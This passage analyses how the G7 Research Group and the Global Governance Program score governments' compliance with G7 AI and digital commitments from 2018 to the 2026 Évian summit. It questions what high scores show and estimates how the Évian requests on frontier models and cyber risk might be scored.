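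Although the score was 88%, 75% of the members complied fully. If all eight had done only part of what they promised, the score would have been 50%. If seven had complied fully and the United States had done nothing, the total would still have been 6 and the score 87.5%, although a promise about frontier models would be worth much less without the United States.

### The scores for AI

| Summit | Promise | Score |
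|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix 2018 | Promote retraining for new jobs | 75% |
| Biarritz 2019 | Explore ways to advance work on AI and share research | 100% |
| Cornwall 2021 | Rally partners around a human-centred approach to AI | 94% |
| Hiroshima 2023 | Have ministers set up the Hiroshima AI Process | 100% |
| Apulia 2024 | Work to ensure that AI fosters equal opportunities at work | 94% |
| Kananaskis 2025 | Work with developing countries to close digital divides | 94% |
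| Kananaskis 2025 | Sustain investment in AI programmes for small companies | 88% |
| Kananaskis 2025 | Adopt AI to strengthen energy systems and supply chains | 88% |

The promise on digital divides is in the leaders' statement on AI but covers digital technology more widely. All three Kananaskis promises in the table scored above that summit's average of 80%.

Kirton averages the four scores up to 2023 and gets 92%, compared with 78% for G7 promises on all subjects since the summits began. He concludes that what the leaders promise together, "their governments then do back home". Four promises are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, and even the eight in the table are a small part of the roughly 105 AI commitments he counts between 2018 and 2025.

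Compliance is lower in a larger sample. Scott's *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation* counts 332 commitments on digital subjects, including AI and quantum technology. The group has assessed 22 of them and found average compliance of 74%, slightly below the figure for all subjects. Scott reports that the United Kingdom has the highest compliance, at 90%, while the United States, France and Germany have 76% and Italy has 51%.

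### Whether a high score means that anything changed

A government could earn full marks on the Biarritz promise without reaching a conclusion about AI or acting on one. Byrd explains that the analysts divided the promise into four parts: exploring ways to understand AI better, exploring ways to share research results, exploring ways to share best practices, and supporting international best practices. Setting up a working group or funding research could count as exploring. Any three parts earned full marks, and all eight members received them.

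The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) applied a stricter standard to the Apulia summit. To get full marks (+1) on equal opportunities, a member needed at least four "strong actions", such as funding a retraining programme or supporting tools that make work more accessible. Attending a meeting or making a supportive speech counted only as a weak action. Only France fell short. The scores still measured what governments did, so a country could get +1 even if opportunities at work became less equal.

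They also don't have to show that a summit caused the action. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), which sets out the method, allows a government that fulfils a promise by chance to count as complying. This is understandable, since outsiders rarely know why a government acted, but it means a member can get credit for a policy it would have adopted anyway.

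Governments' own accounts have the same weakness. *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*, from Canada's industry department, ISED, lists Japan's AI Act among the measures that members have taken, but Japan enacted it in May 2025, a month before the Kananaskis summit. G7 France: The Évian Summit's *From commitments to coordination* cites the EU's InvestAI programme, which aims to raise €200 billion, as progress since Kananaskis, while Bitter cites it as an attempt to depend less on the United States. Both descriptions may be fair, but the second would give the EU a reason to invest whatever the G7 had promised.

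In the available figures, weakly worded promises scored lower than firm ones, the opposite of what would be expected if easy promises were inflating the scores. On energy, members' compliance averaged 86% for strongly binding promises and 81% for weakly binding ones, according to Kokotsis, the Research Group's director of research. The Global Governance Program found a much larger gap halfway through the Kananaskis year, with 78% for firm promises and 35% for weak ones, but it had halved the weak promises' scores to penalise their lack of ambition. Without that penalty, the weak promises averaged about 70%, still lower than the firm ones.

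Leaders may use firm words mainly when their governments already intend to act, which would make firm promises look easier to keep than they are. Besides promises to talk, the weak group also includes promises to continue an existing policy, such as sustaining investment in AI for small companies, and those can be expensive.

The lowest score from Kananaskis, 31%, went to a promise in the weak group, to develop a roadmap for critical minerals markets. The leaders reaffirmed a G7 roadmap of that name at Évian, so one exists, and the analysts evidently wanted more from each member than a shared document. If they had applied that standard to the Biarritz promise to explore AI, its 100% score might have been much lower.

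A high score is therefore reasonable evidence that governments were active on a subject, but poor evidence that the summit prompted them, and almost no evidence of whether the problem became smaller.

### The case for repeating soft promises

Nicholas Bayne, a former British diplomat who has written extensively about the summits, argues that they succeed because leaders keep returning to problems that take more than a year to solve. In his view, a promise that looks empty one year can lead to a better one later.

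The G7 took seven years to move from a one-line promise on AI in small companies to a practical blueprint, but each later step built on earlier work. At Charlevoix the leaders promised only to promote the use of AI in these companies. In 2024 they agreed to cooperate on it, and Italy's presidency produced a report on what helps and hinders companies. The Kananaskis leaders used that report for their roadmap, and their ministers then published the blueprint.

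The Global Partnership also supports Bayne's view. It outlasted the vague Biarritz promise and was available when the Hiroshima leaders wanted help in 2023. The Biarritz promise to explore AI and the promise to set up the Hiroshima process both scored 100%, although the Hiroshima promise led to the code of conduct. The scores are annual, so they cannot capture a difference that takes years to appear.

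Repeating a promise can help ensure it is kept, but the leaders at Évian did not reaffirm those from Kananaskis. Non-binding promises are most likely to produce results when they create an organisation, a budget or a group of officials to continue the work. The leaders at least addressed their Évian requests to groups that already meet regularly.

### The fall in digital promises at Évian

Digital subjects, including AI and quantum technology, accounted for 70 of the 148 commitments at Kananaskis, or 47%. Kirton puts 10 of the 172 Évian commitments, or about 6%, in this category, and all 10 concern the safety of minors.

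The number of digital commitments fell by 60, from 70 to 10, mainly because Macron replaced nearly all of Carney's subjects with his own. Bitter attributes the fall in their share largely to the high total at Évian and the space that wars and economic problems took up. But the total explains very little, because 70 digital commitments would still have been 41% of the 172 made there.

Kananaskis also had an unusually high share of digital commitments. By Kirton's counts, digital subjects made up about 8% of the commitments at Charlevoix and at Hiroshima, and 7% at Apulia. Only Biarritz, with 22 of 71 commitments, came close to Kananaskis. Évian's 6% was therefore roughly a return to normal, though frontier models were causing much more alarm by then.

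Kirton's figure leaves out the three sentences on frontier models because he classes the whole growth statement as macroeconomic. But his list for Apulia includes a request that labour ministers write a plan and a line in which the leaders "encourage" competition authorities to monitor the AI industry. By that standard, the Évian requests could count too, though adding three more digital commitments would raise the share only to about 8%.

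### How the Évian requests might score

The G7 Research Group had published no compliance report on Évian by early December 2026, but the group's method gives a good idea of what its analysts would look for.

| Évian request | Evidence that could count | Public record by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Finance ministers and central bank governors discuss AI further | A meeting after 17 June with AI on the agenda, preferably with supervisors and tech companies | They discussed frontier models and cyber risk in Bangkok in October |
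| The Cyber Expert Group shares information and identifies best practices | A paper on frontier models, or an official account of how members now exchange warnings | No paper and no account; ministers discussed exercises |
| Cybersecurity agencies have further dialogue | A meeting or joint statement on frontier models | No published result |

The finance ministers' score for the Bangkok meeting would depend on how analysts read the request. If analysts accepted any discussion of AI, every member would get +1, for a score of 100%. If they also expected tech companies to take part and ministers to cover productivity and jobs, they might give every member 0, for a score of 50%.

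The Cyber Expert Group, by contrast, could exchange warnings every week and still score 0%, because it does so in confidence. Under the Global Governance Program's rules, a member gets −1 if analysts search thoroughly and find no evidence. Analysts might accept the planned exercises as work in progress and raise the score to 50%. A public paper on frontier models would be more likely to count as evidence, though it could be less useful to banks than the confidential warnings. The simulated attack in May would not count because it took place before the summit.

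A change since Évian would be better evidence than another meeting. For example, a supervisor might report that warnings now reach its counterparts in a day instead of a week, or a central bank might change its rules for banks because of the group's advice. Neither would prove that the leaders' request caused the change.

The Research Group's interim report on Kananaskis covered actions up to 28 December 2025, and the final report appeared just before Évian. On the same schedule, an interim report on Évian would come out in early 2027 and a final one before that year's American summit. The group may not score the AI requests, because it tries to choose promises in proportion to the number of commitments in each document. A selection of 20 would include about two from the growth statement, and those could just as easily be about energy or trade as about AI.
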